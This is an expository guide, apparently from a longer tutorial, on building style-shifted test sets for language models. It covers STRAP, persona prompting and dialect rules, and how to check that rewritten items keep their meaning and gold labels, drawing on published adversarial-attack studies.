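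The alternative is to average each measure over the whole test set and then combine the averages. Suppose a "Shakespeare" system receives two sentences. It copies one unchanged, and for the other it outputs "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" The copy scores 1 for meaning and 0 for style. Suppose the quotation scores 0 for meaning and 1 for style. Both score 1 for fluency. The averages are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency, and their geometric mean is a fairly high 0.63. J is correctly 0, because the system has not rewritten either sentence.

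Krishna and colleagues built this system for a dataset of formal and informal English. It copied 40% of the inputs and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. Its geometric mean was 58.9, slightly above the 58.7 and 58.5 of two leading systems. On J, which combines the measures sentence by sentence, it scored 7.3, against 20.0 and 18.6 for those systems and 45.5 for STRAP. Only three of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed gave an absolute score that combined the measures this way.

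J is useful for choosing between rewriters but less useful for deciding whether a test set is usable, because it counts failures of style and meaning equally. A sentence with too little of the target style only makes the test easier, but one with the wrong meaning may be an invalid test item. Testers should therefore report the separate scores alongside J. When people judged meaning and grammar, 71 of the 150 greedy Shakespeare outputs succeeded on every criterion, compared with 37 at p = 0.9.

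### Where STRAP goes wrong

The paraphraser causes many of the errors, and the inverse paraphraser then puts them into the target style. In one of Krishna and colleagues' examples, the input was "Have you importuned him by any means?" The paraphraser replaced the rare verb "importune" (to pester) with "import", producing "did you ever try to import him?" The final biblical version, "hast thou ever tried to import him?", is fluent and in the right style but makes no sense.

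The paraphraser also drops words. It rewrote "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" as a tweet about a machine made of straw, omitting the carbon. This change would invalidate a question about materials.

The inverse paraphraser adds material, usually material common in its training text. The paraphraser preserved a remark about classes at a place called Ray Hubbard, but the inverse paraphraser for Shakespearean style moved the classes to "the house of the Dukedom". Biblical output tends to gain religious language. A song lyric that calls someone the sun that lights the singer's world gained the words "thou art my righteousness", and an appeal for clemency ended with "forgive us our trespasses". Similar additions to a film review could make the praise warmer or the blame more solemn than the critic intended.

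Smaller changes in meaning are harder to spot. "Knoxville aint for me" became "I'm not in Knoxville", and then "i don't know Knoxville". All three are plausible, but only the original expresses dislike of the city. If this were a review of Knoxville, the gold label would be wrong for both rewrites.

A tester should save the paraphrase along with the final sentence, because it shows which of the two models made a mistake. The paraphrase can also serve as a rough neutral rewrite. If the model under test already gets the paraphrase wrong, the target style is probably not the main cause of the error. STRAP can supply candidates for a search-guided alteration too, as it did for Qi and colleagues (2021).

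*RT-SFT* (2026) keeps the two-step design of neutralizing a sentence and then restoring the style, but neutralizes by translating the sentence into another language and back. It uses larger language models than GPT-2 for the restoration and covers Shakespearean, formal, medical and non-toxic English.

### Instructing a language model

Most testers now ask a large language model for the rewrite, which needs no training and works for any style that someone can describe. In a typical prompt, *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) asks for a paraphrase that preserves the original meaning in the style of Shakespeare, "using archaic language and poetic devices". Poetic devices such as metaphors change more than vocabulary and syntax, so a tester interested only in archaic English should leave them out of the prompt.

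Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* that results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and that models trained further on the task still did significantly better than prompted ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, but sensitivity to prompts is a good reason to publish the exact prompt and model version. The rewrites are also worth publishing, since companies withdraw old models.

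A **style guide** is an instruction of a few sentences that names the features to use, such as slang, emojis or a formal tone. It gives the tester direct control, for example to make two test sets that differ only in formality. However, the rewriter does only what the guide mentions, and guides also limit how varied the text can be. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* cites an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which simply naming a demographic group matched that group's writing better than an explicit guide did.

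*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* gives a model a description of a person and lets it choose the style. It starts with 100 descriptions of jobs and interests, chosen to differ as much as possible in wording. It pairs each description with each of twelve attributes, such as "teenager", "college-graduate" or a native language, which gives 1,200 versions of every test item. The model may decline to rewrite an item if it can't do so properly. This method produces far more variety than anyone could write style guides for, but nobody can predict what the style will be.

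The style may hardly change at all. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, rewrote 800 user messages with descriptions of different lengths. Their aim was to make training data, but the results apply equally to tests:

| What the rewriter received | Words | Style adopted | Request kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| A short persona | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
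| A profile that describes the person's writing | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| A full profile with a setting for each writing habit | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The short personas follow the format of PersonaHub, the collection from which *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* took its 100 descriptions. Their low score is partly expected, because they don't describe how the person types. The rewriter also had instructions to keep persona traits subtle. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* measured more linguistic variety in its rewrites than in the original questions, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. But a tester who uses short personas should check that the style has changed before concluding that a model can handle the change.

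The format of the description matters too. Doan and colleagues compared a description in one or two sentences with a list of separate settings for features such as capitals, punctuation, emojis and typos. An automatic judge preferred the list version's style in 60% of pairs and the prose version's in 33%, and the two versions kept the user's intent equally often. The rewriter nearly always got emojis right, but it barely shortened messages for people who write briefly, so a test of terse users made this way would probably contain few terse messages.

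Rewriters also overuse greetings, slang and emojis, which appeared several times more often in the rewrites than in real users' messages. Telling the rewriter to use at most two such markers per message largely fixed this. It also helped to replace quoted text, code, web addresses and numbers with placeholders before rewriting and restore them afterwards, so that the rewriter couldn't turn "$1,500" into "about a grand and a half" in a math question.

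A lenient judge found that the rewrites in Doan and colleagues' full collection preserved the intent in 96.6% of cases. Under a stricter check that also counted added, dropped or widened requests, about three in four messages kept exactly the same request. An added request can change the right answer in a test, though it may be harmless in training data.

A tester can also show the model a few samples of someone's writing and ask for more in the same style. This is attractive for styles that have no name, such as the way one customer writes emails. However, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this method with over 400 everyday authors and concluded that language models still struggle to imitate them.

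*HyperStyler* (2026), which presents a system trained specifically to imitate individual authors, reports similar results from a more recent comparison. People compared each rewrite with its source text and chose the one closer to the target author's style. They chose GPT-5.4's rewrite 47% of the time, so by this measure GPT-5.4 did no better than leaving the text unchanged. They chose HyperStyler's rewrite 61% of the time, and the two systems scored almost the same on preserving content.

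Language models' imitations of a person's writing sometimes deceive software that checks authorship. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations failed and another in which more strategic attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. Famous styles are easier to imitate, since models have trained on both Shakespeare and thousands of parodies of him. For an ordinary person's style, a tester who can collect that person's real messages should use those instead of imitations.

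### Converting dialect by rule

Linguists have documented how dialects differ from standard English, so a program can apply the differences as rules. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) introduced the main tool for this. It covers 50 English dialects and 189 grammatical features, drawn from eWAVE, a catalog that linguists compiled from published fieldwork.

Each rule first looks for a grammatical pattern. Colloquial Singapore English, for instance, has a passive formed with "give". The program finds a passive verb, its subject and the person doing the action, and rearranges them so that "he was scolded by the teacher" becomes "he give the teacher scold". Other rules drop the "-s" from "he speaks English" or replace "there" with "it" to produce "it's some food in the fridge". The program applies a feature every time if it is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is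 neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

With rule-based rewriting, the tester knows exactly what changed. If a model fails on Indian English, the tester can switch off dialect features one at a time to find the cause, which is impossible with STRAP or a prompted model. The rules are also meant to preserve meaning, and they don't add opinions or drop details.

Native speakers checked the rules on about 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. Accuracy was lower for whole questions, with speakers accepting 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66.1% of those in Indian English. The more features a sentence contains, the more likely it is to have an error. If each feature is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a question with eight of them is entirely right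 only 66% of the time.

The speakers then corrected or removed the faulty changes in the Chicano and Indian English questions. BERT scored 77.2 on the original questions, 70.8 on the uncorrected Indian English versions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. The uncorrected questions therefore made the loss look 1.5 points, or nearly a third, larger than it was. Ziems and colleagues think this happened because the program uses dialect features more densely than some people do.

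Unchanged questions dilute the accuracy drop for Chicano English. The rewriting program changed only 21.6% of the questions, compared with 85.4% for Indian English, because Chicano English is so close to standard American English. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) found that, on average across other test sets, more than 88% of items were altered for every dialect except Chicano English.

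The rules also leave out vocabulary. A Singaporean sentence from Multi-VALUE has Singaporean grammar but none of the local words, and its spelling follows linguists' transcriptions of speech, which may not be how people type. *EnDive* (2025), a set of test questions in five dialects, used GPT-4o instead, with three eWAVE examples for each dialect in its prompts. It argued that a language model can take context into account, which rules can't. This is an advantage, and GPT-4o can also supply local words, but three examples can't guarantee an authentic dialect. The tester also loses the record of which features changed, and GPT-4o's output has its own stylistic patterns.

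### The rewriter's own style

When a language model rewrites a text, it changes more than the prompt asks for, and it tends to make the same changes each time. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of the results. When given a general request to improve the story, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

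Changing the prompt reduced the shift only a little. The average shift was 1.11 standard deviations with a prompt to "improve" the story and 1.16 with a prompt to just "rewrite" it. With a prompt to preserve the author's voice, it fell to 0.76, which is still large. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, barely changed the pattern. The choice of model mattered more, as GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as the other two models.

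These prompts covered only neutral rewrites and light changes of tone, so they don't show how much polish remains when a model writes as Shakespeare or as a teenager. GPT-2 gave the rewrites a higher probability than the original stories, which means that rewriting made the text more predictable. A tester who wants unfamiliar text may therefore end up with text that is more familiar to a language model than what people wrote.

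Language models also tend to shift text towards one variety of English when they rewrite it. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a scientific paper. On abstracts published up to 2015, one classifier recognized 56% of those by British authors before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards, while its recognition of American authors rose from 70% to 77%. The rewriting prompts ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. This tendency is a problem for testers who want a model to rewrite sentences in Indian English or in a Japanese speaker's English.

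Some of the changes alter the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars with the students' own revisions. The models made large changes in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits, while the students made small changes in different directions. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In a "grammar" edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

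Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models roughly doubled the amount of positive and negative emotional language. Van Nuenen found that emotion words rose by only 14%. Extra emotional words make it easier to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, so a model could do better on the rewritten reviews than on the originals, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it handles the new style well. Words such as "because" became less common in van Nuenen's rewrites, which could hurt a test with questions about causes.

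A model told to keep the content of a text while changing its style may still change the content. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a model told to rewrite advice in a different register while keeping its verdict and stance. The median length grew from 51 to 116 words, and only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the original persona. Over a third of the stoical answers became comforting.

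This also applies to STRAP, although its inverse paraphrasers learn from real text. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) studied systems that add random noise while rewriting a text to hide who wrote it. One was a GPT-2 paraphraser, the same kind of model as STRAP's. Even with almost no noise, its output stayed in the style of the paraphrases it had trained on. By contrast, the output of a system based on a masked language model moved back towards the original style as the noise decreased.

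In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) asked models to continue a text in the same style. Most drifted towards denser, more explicit prose, but some stayed very close to the original. Testers should therefore try several rewriters on a small sample before choosing one. Human readers are not enough to judge the sample, because in Doan and colleagues' study people took 59% of the rewrites for human writing, yet a trained classifier could tell them from the real messages.

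If the rewriter has a style of its own, comparing the original items with the rewritten ones mixes two effects. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* separates them by having the same model also rewrite every item in Standard American English. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the originals, 86% on these rewrites and 80% on a persona's version. Rewriting accounts for four points of the drop and the persona's style for the other six. The split is approximate, because the rewriter's own style may be stronger in plain prose than in a teenager's slang. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* also repeats the rewriting with a second model. If the six-point drop appears when Gemma rewrites the items but not when Qwen does, it comes from Gemma's version of the persona rather than from the way such a person writes.

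## Checking that the meaning and the correct answer survive

Rewriters drop details, add praise and choose words with the wrong sense, so the gold label is no longer correct for some altered items. A tester needs to estimate how many items are damaged in this way before scoring. Published estimates vary widely, largely because researchers applied different standards.

### Meaning, label and naturalness

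An altered item can keep the original's meaning, keep its gold label, or read naturally, and none of these guarantees the others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. More often, the meaning changes but the label stays the same. The freest Shakespearean version of the family-trauma review turned trauma into maiming, but the critic still liked the film.

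Text can also keep its label but sound unlike anything a person would write. TextFooler, the search program that takes near-synonyms from word vectors, changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call a text natural if readers believe that a person wrote it. For style tests, a better standard is whether someone who did write in that style could have produced the sentence, because no reader will believe that a modern critic wrote "hath" in earnest.

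Keeping the correct label unchanged matters most for measuring the accuracy drop, because otherwise an answer marked wrong may not be the model's mistake. Preserving the meaning is a stricter standard, useful when the tester can't tell in advance which details the answer depends on. How natural the rewritten text sounds affects how far the result applies to real users.

### What counts as style depends on the task

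Intensifiers and other words of degree are often a matter of style, but in sentiment tests they can affect the correct answer. "Good" and "very good" are both positive, but they may get different star ratings. Even when the only labels are positive and negative, a change of degree can change the correct label for a borderline review. One review in Morris and colleagues' sample said that a film's strengths "make for a mildly entertaining 77 minutes". TextFooler changed this to "pose for a marginally comical 77 minutes", and the classifier switched from positive to negative, as many readers would.

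In hate speech detection, a slur may be the main evidence for the label. A rewriter asked for formal English will tend to replace the slur with a neutral word, and the post may then no longer be hateful. Keeping the slur makes the label more likely to stay correct, but it also makes the test easier. The same is true of keeping opinion words in film reviews.

Hedges matter more in medical advice than in film reviews, where adding "I guess" changes little. Adding "please check with your doctor" to advice about a dose makes wrong advice less wrong and correct advice sound less certain. Testers should therefore list the features that determine the correct answer for their task before they write the rewriting prompt.

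### How often people accept substituted words

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, a program that repeatedly recombines altered sentences. Through an online marketplace, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per combination of program and dataset. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and said on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4, for "agree", but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

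*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported a much better result. Its raters judged whether each altered sentence was similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues attribute the high score to this kind of question. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. But the ratings in the stricter study were noisy, since on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer.

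Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 378 participants, nine search programs and over 3,000 short reviews of films and businesses. Participants saw altered reviews mixed with unrelated unaltered ones. They labeled each as positive or negative and said whether a computer had changed it. Later they compared altered reviews with their originals. These are the results for six of the programs:

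| Program | Source of new words | Readers gave the gold label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Readers suspected a computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
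| None (unaltered reviews) | | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

How natural a rewritten review looks is a poor guide to whether its gold label still holds. Of the six attacks, BAE produced the most natural-looking reviews, but its reviews were among the least likely to keep their labels. BAE chooses replacements with a masked language model, which finds words that fit the sentence even if they change the opinion. TextFooler's reviews nearly always kept their labels, although readers thought the meaning had shifted and usually noticed that the text had been altered.

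Across all nine programs, readers gave the gold label to 71.9% of altered reviews. They disagreed with it on the other 28%, but also on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only 17 points of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put all 28% in the wrong class, without subtracting the 11%. A 17-point difference would mean that about 22% of altered reviews were damaged if the damage always reversed the opinion, or about 44% if damaged reviews became impossible to judge and readers guessed. Both estimates assume that undamaged altered reviews are as easy to label as unaltered ones.

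Some of the 11% may come from gold labels that were wrong before the attack. One review in Morris and colleagues' sample says that missteps take a "fascinating, riveting story" and "send it down the path of the mundane". BERT classified it as positive. The attack starts only from sentences where the model's label matches the gold label, so the gold label must also have been positive. After TextFooler changed a few words, BERT classified the review as negative. This counted as a successful attack, although negative is the better label for both versions.

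Limiting the number of changed words does little to preserve the meaning or the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made a review less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the gold label. Even a single substitution can change the meaning, as when TextFooler turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable".

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet instead of human judges to check 26,600 word replacements that the PWWS attack had made in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense used in the original sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it".

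These percentages probably make the damage look worse than it is. WordNet divides senses very finely, and the program that chose the sense of each original word can make mistakes. PWWS also kept the gold label for about three-quarters of Dyrmishi and colleagues' reviews. Those were reviews rather than news, but this suggests that many poor synonyms don't change the label.

Other sources of candidates did worse on the same measure. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense among the 30 nearest words in TextFooler's vector space, and 0.08 among BERT's 30 best fillers for a blank. Most of the other candidates had no WordNet relation to the original word. Some of these may still be good substitutes, but Chiang and Lee didn't have people check them.

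The harshest estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined people's ratings of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they studied failed to preserve meaning. A figure this high is plausible if every replacement has to be acceptable. TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical news item. If each replacement independently has an 80% chance of being acceptable, all nine are acceptable only 13% of the time. Most of the items with an unacceptable replacement could still have the same topic label.

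Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, had people judge items that four alteration programs produced from five datasets. They found that 44% were false alarms, meaning that the software being tested was right and the recorded label was wrong.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used automatic filters and then crowd workers to select items for AdvGLUE. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the candidates, for changing too many words or for failing to fool two other models. Five trained workers then labeled each remaining item, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four workers agreed and their answer matched the gold label. The workers failed to agree on about 30% to 40% of these items, and agreed on a different label for another 20% to 30%. The paper describes around 90% of the candidates as invalid or ambiguous, but that figure includes candidates that the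 automatic filters removed.

### An attack that rewrites whole sentences

A search that rewrites whole sentences has more ways to change an item's meaning or correct answer than one that substitutes words. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a search-guided attack from STRAP, the GPT-2 rewriter behind the Shakespearean film reviews. Their program rewrote each sentence in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics, then tested the versions on a classifier one at a time. It could repeat this with new random seeds until a version caused an error or it had made 50 queries. If several versions caused errors, it kept the one a sentence encoder rated most similar to the original.

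They attacked BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, which labeled 88% to 93% of the original items correctly. The attack succeeded on the following shares of items:

| Task | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| News topics | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

Qi and colleagues sampled 200 of the successful rewrites of film reviews and had three people judge whether each had the same sentiment as its original. By majority vote, only 99 (49.5%) did. About half of the apparent errors on film reviews are therefore not evidence against the classifiers, and the near-total failure rate overstates how badly they cope with style. With 200 items the sampling error is about seven points either way, so the result is not clearly better than the 43% for SCPN, a rival program that changes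 a sentence's syntax.

If the 49.5% applies equally to BERT, the attack found a rewrite that fooled BERT and kept the original sentiment for about 45% of the reviews. That is still a large share, but the attack had up to 50 tries at each review, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how often BERT would misclassify a review rewritten just once in a biblical or Shakespearean style.

Qi and colleagues print one review in all five styles. The original calls a film about "hell houses", which are haunted-house shows staged by churches, "an eye-opener". Four of the rewrites call it a "great" eye-opener, and the classifier labeled all four correctly. The tweet version does not add "great", and the classifier labeled it negative. The added praise may well have made the other four easier to classify than the original. The tweet version also refers to the "theatrical phenomenon of hell", without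 the houses. This changes the meaning, which Qi and colleagues say the rewrite keeps, but leaves the correct label the same.

The attack succeeded least often on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on abusive words that are hard to replace by paraphrasing. If so, the success rate was lower more because those words survived the rewriting than because the classifiers can handle changes in style.

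### Why failures contain so many damaged items

Qi and colleagues' sample contained only rewrites that had fooled a classifier. A random sample of STRAP's output would probably contain less damage, because damaged items are much more likely than intact ones to count as failures. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 rewrites are damaged, and that the model disagrees with the gold label on 90% of the damaged items and 5% of the intact ones:

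| | Rewrites | Counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged | 100 | 90 |
| Intact | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Two-thirds of the failures are damaged items, although only a tenth of the rewrites are. In general, if d is the share of damaged rewrites, a the failure rate on damaged items and b the failure rate on intact ones, then

share of failures that are damaged = d·a / (d·a + (1 − d)·b)

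The problem gets worse as models improve. If a better model fails on only 1% of intact rewrites, damaged ones make up 91% of its failures. A test set that was good enough for BERT can therefore be useless for a much stronger model, because most of the stronger model's apparent failures are due to wrong labels.

This selection also affects fixed tests. The first model's accuracy is 86.5% on all 1,000 rewrites and 95% on the intact ones. A search for rewrites that fool the model makes the problem worse because it chooses its output from the model's failures. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compares the same paraphrasing model before and after training it to fool a classifier of financial news. Before training, the model rarely fooled the classifier, but all of its successful paraphrases in a small human check kept their labels. After training,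 it fooled the classifier far more often, but only 59% of the successful paraphrases checked kept their labels.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a milder effect. Its program starts from an original sentence and looks for similar sentences in which replacing one word with a synonym flips a classifier's prediction. After the swap, people saw no change in sentiment in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the sentences the program found.

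AdvGLUE's automatic filter has the same weakness, because it kept only items that fooled all three models. If an edit turns a positive review negative, any competent classifier will label it negative and be marked wrong against the old label. The filter therefore tends to keep items whose correct answer has changed, which made the human check that followed essential.

### What automatic checks miss

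People are slow and expensive, so most testers use programs for at least part of the checking, but many of these programs have had little testing. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers and found 35 automatic measures of whether content survives. Researchers had compared only 15 with human judgments. The most common measure counts the word sequences the rewrite shares with the original, so it penalizes the changes a style transfer is supposed to make.

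**Embedding similarity** is the usual alternative. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the tester discards rewrites whose vectors are too far from the original's. This method is good at catching rewrites that change the subject but poor at catching negation. "I like the movie" and "I do not like the movie" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors tend to be close.

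Chiang and Lee measured this weakness by replacing up to ten words in news items and comparing the encoder's vectors before and after. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when random common words were used as replacements, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.8, while many attacks accept anything above about 0.85. No threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones, because their scores overlapped so much.

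Huang and colleagues explain that the unchanged words swamp the changed one. Their own program, AEON, also compares short windows of up to five tokens around each change. It combines the lowest window similarity, the average window similarity and the similarity of the whole texts:

score = λ₁ · lowest + λ₂ · average + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) · whole text

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the windows count. In one example from the AEON paper, an iPhone is "100% indicted" instead of "100% charged". The two words are synonyms in a courtroom, but the window around them shows that the sentence is about a battery. AEON beat the other measures tested in the paper, but given one damaged and one intact item, it would rank them correctly only about 74% of the time. It is also less suited to whole-sentence rewriting, which changes almost every window.

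Similarity between single words has a different bias. Chiang and Lee found that TextFooler's vectors separate synonyms from opposites almost perfectly but score other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as even more similar than synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favors ungrammatical forms of the original word over real synonyms. A grammar checker may miss these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news item, LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item.

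**Entailment in both directions** is a stricter test of meaning. An entailment model judges whether one text must be true if another is. If the original and the rewrite entail each other, they should mean the same thing. When the test fails, the direction of the failure suggests what went wrong. If the rewrite dropped a detail, it usually doesn't entail the original, and if it added one, the original usually doesn't entail the rewrite. A lost "not" breaks the entailment in both directions.

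This check rejects many items that a tester could use. The rewritten tweet about the "phenomenon of hell" no longer entails the original, although both are favorable. The check is also awkward for questions, which are neither true nor false, so the tester has to combine each question with its answer first. And an entailment model can fail on strange wording. DeBERTa has the best average AdvGLUE score that Wang and colleagues report, but it scored below 60% on the benchmark's main entailment task. Those items were chosen to cause errors in similar models, and newer models are better, but a tester shouldn't assume that the checker handles Shakespearean English any better than the model under test.

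**A language model as judge** can apply a standard written for the task, such as "would a moderator still remove this post?", which is a major advantage over a similarity score. But the verdict depends heavily on the instructions, as it did in the lenient and strict checks of Doan and colleagues' persona rewrites. A judge from the same model family as the rewriter may also misread a text in the same way.

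### A rubric that keeps wrong answers wrong

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, studied linear probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct. They needed rewrites of both true and false statements, so they paired each of 500 MedQA exam questions with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinician's note and an internet user, which gave 4,000 items.

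The rewriter tended to correct the wrong answers as it rewrote them. A reader might call this an improvement, but it destroys the gold label. Mishra and colleagues' prompts therefore included an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong in the new style. Two language models from other companies then judged the rewrites with yes-or-no questions. Besides asking about content, style and fluency, the rubric fails a rewrite if

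- a correct answer has become wrong, or a wrong answer has become correct;
- the rewrite adds a hedge or disclaimer about whether the answer is correct.

The judges gave the same verdict more than 92% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But when nearly every rewrite passes, two judges will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

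If each judge passes 93% of items, chance agreement is about 87%, and an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.39. Mishra and colleagues' kappas were between 0.31 and 0.49, so the judges often disagreed about which rewrites were bad.

In a later round, the judges disagreed widely about the 300 wrong answers in the three non-textbook styles for the 100 questions kept for testing. With the same rubric and cutoff, GPT-5 Nano flagged 120 of them and Grok 4.3 flagged one. A study that used only one of these judges could have reported that 40% of its wrong answers were damaged or that almost none were, depending on the judge.

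Mishra and colleagues addressed this by running the analysis with each judge. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Probes trained on textbook wording scored about 0.78 on textbook wording and an average of 0.095 lower on the other styles. Removing every question that GPT-5 Nano flagged changed this gap by less than 0.001, so the damage the judges could detect doesn't explain it. Mishra and colleagues add that the true quality lies between the two judges' estimates, but both judges are language models and could miss the same problems.

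One of the study's own examples has this problem. The textbook version asks for the "most frequently encountered" cause of right-sided heart failure, while the internet version asks "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol". The rewrite drops the condition that the cause be the most frequent, so a less common cause becomes a reasonable answer. The gold label is then no longer the only reasonable answer, even if the rewriter leaves the wrong answer untouched, as the rubric requires.

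Checking items one at a time also misses patterns that appear only across the whole set. The rewriter tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. In the rewritten text, word count alone separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77, compared with 0.52 for MedQA's original answer options. Mishra and colleagues still got an average of 0.65 when they trained probes on the original options, so length doesn't explain the whole signal. Testers can find such leaks by comparing length, punctuation and other simple features between labels.

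### Strict filters weaken the test

Stricter thresholds can preserve meaning better, but they can also make an attack succeed far less often. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. On film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, above their pass mark. The success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

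The paper that tested a stricter version of TextFooler concludes that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This is partly right, since many of the earlier successful attacks had clearly damaged the text. But the stricter version also made fewer changes, replacing 11% of words in its successful attacks, compared with 19% for the original. One of these attacks changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which hardly tests vocabulary. The stricter version also missed some acceptable substitutions. The original had fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, but the stricter version found no replacement that worked.

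Filtering a style test by similarity can also lower the measured error rate. A similarity threshold tends to keep weak imitations of the style, because some rewrites score as similar only because the rewriter changed little. Suppose that half of the intact rewrites are mild and half are strong, and that a model gets 4% of the mild ones and 12% of the strong ones wrong. Its true error rate on intact rewrites is 8%. If the filter keeps 90% of the mild ones and 30% of the strong ones, the measured error rate is 6%, even though every remaining label is correct.

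The bias also distorts comparisons between styles. A filter may keep most of the tweets but only a third of the biblical sentences, leaving the biblical set with the reviews that were easiest to rewrite. A tester can limit this by comparing styles only on reviews that passed in all of them, and by reporting how many items the filter removed and how strong the style was before and after filtering. Better still, the tester can use similarity scores to choose which items to check more closely instead of deleting items automatically.

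### A workable order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, and people should judge a sample that no filter has shaped.

1. **Write down the standard.** Say what would change the correct answer in this task, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable changes.
2. **Check the base set.** Have people label a sample of the originals, since a wrong gold label stays wrong after rewriting.
3. **Compare the texts mechanically.** Look for unchanged items, missing negations, and altered names and numbers. Compare the length of the rewrites between labels.
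4. **Flag doubtful items.** Use entailment in both directions, or a similarity score for gross changes of subject, and pass the flagged items on to the next step.
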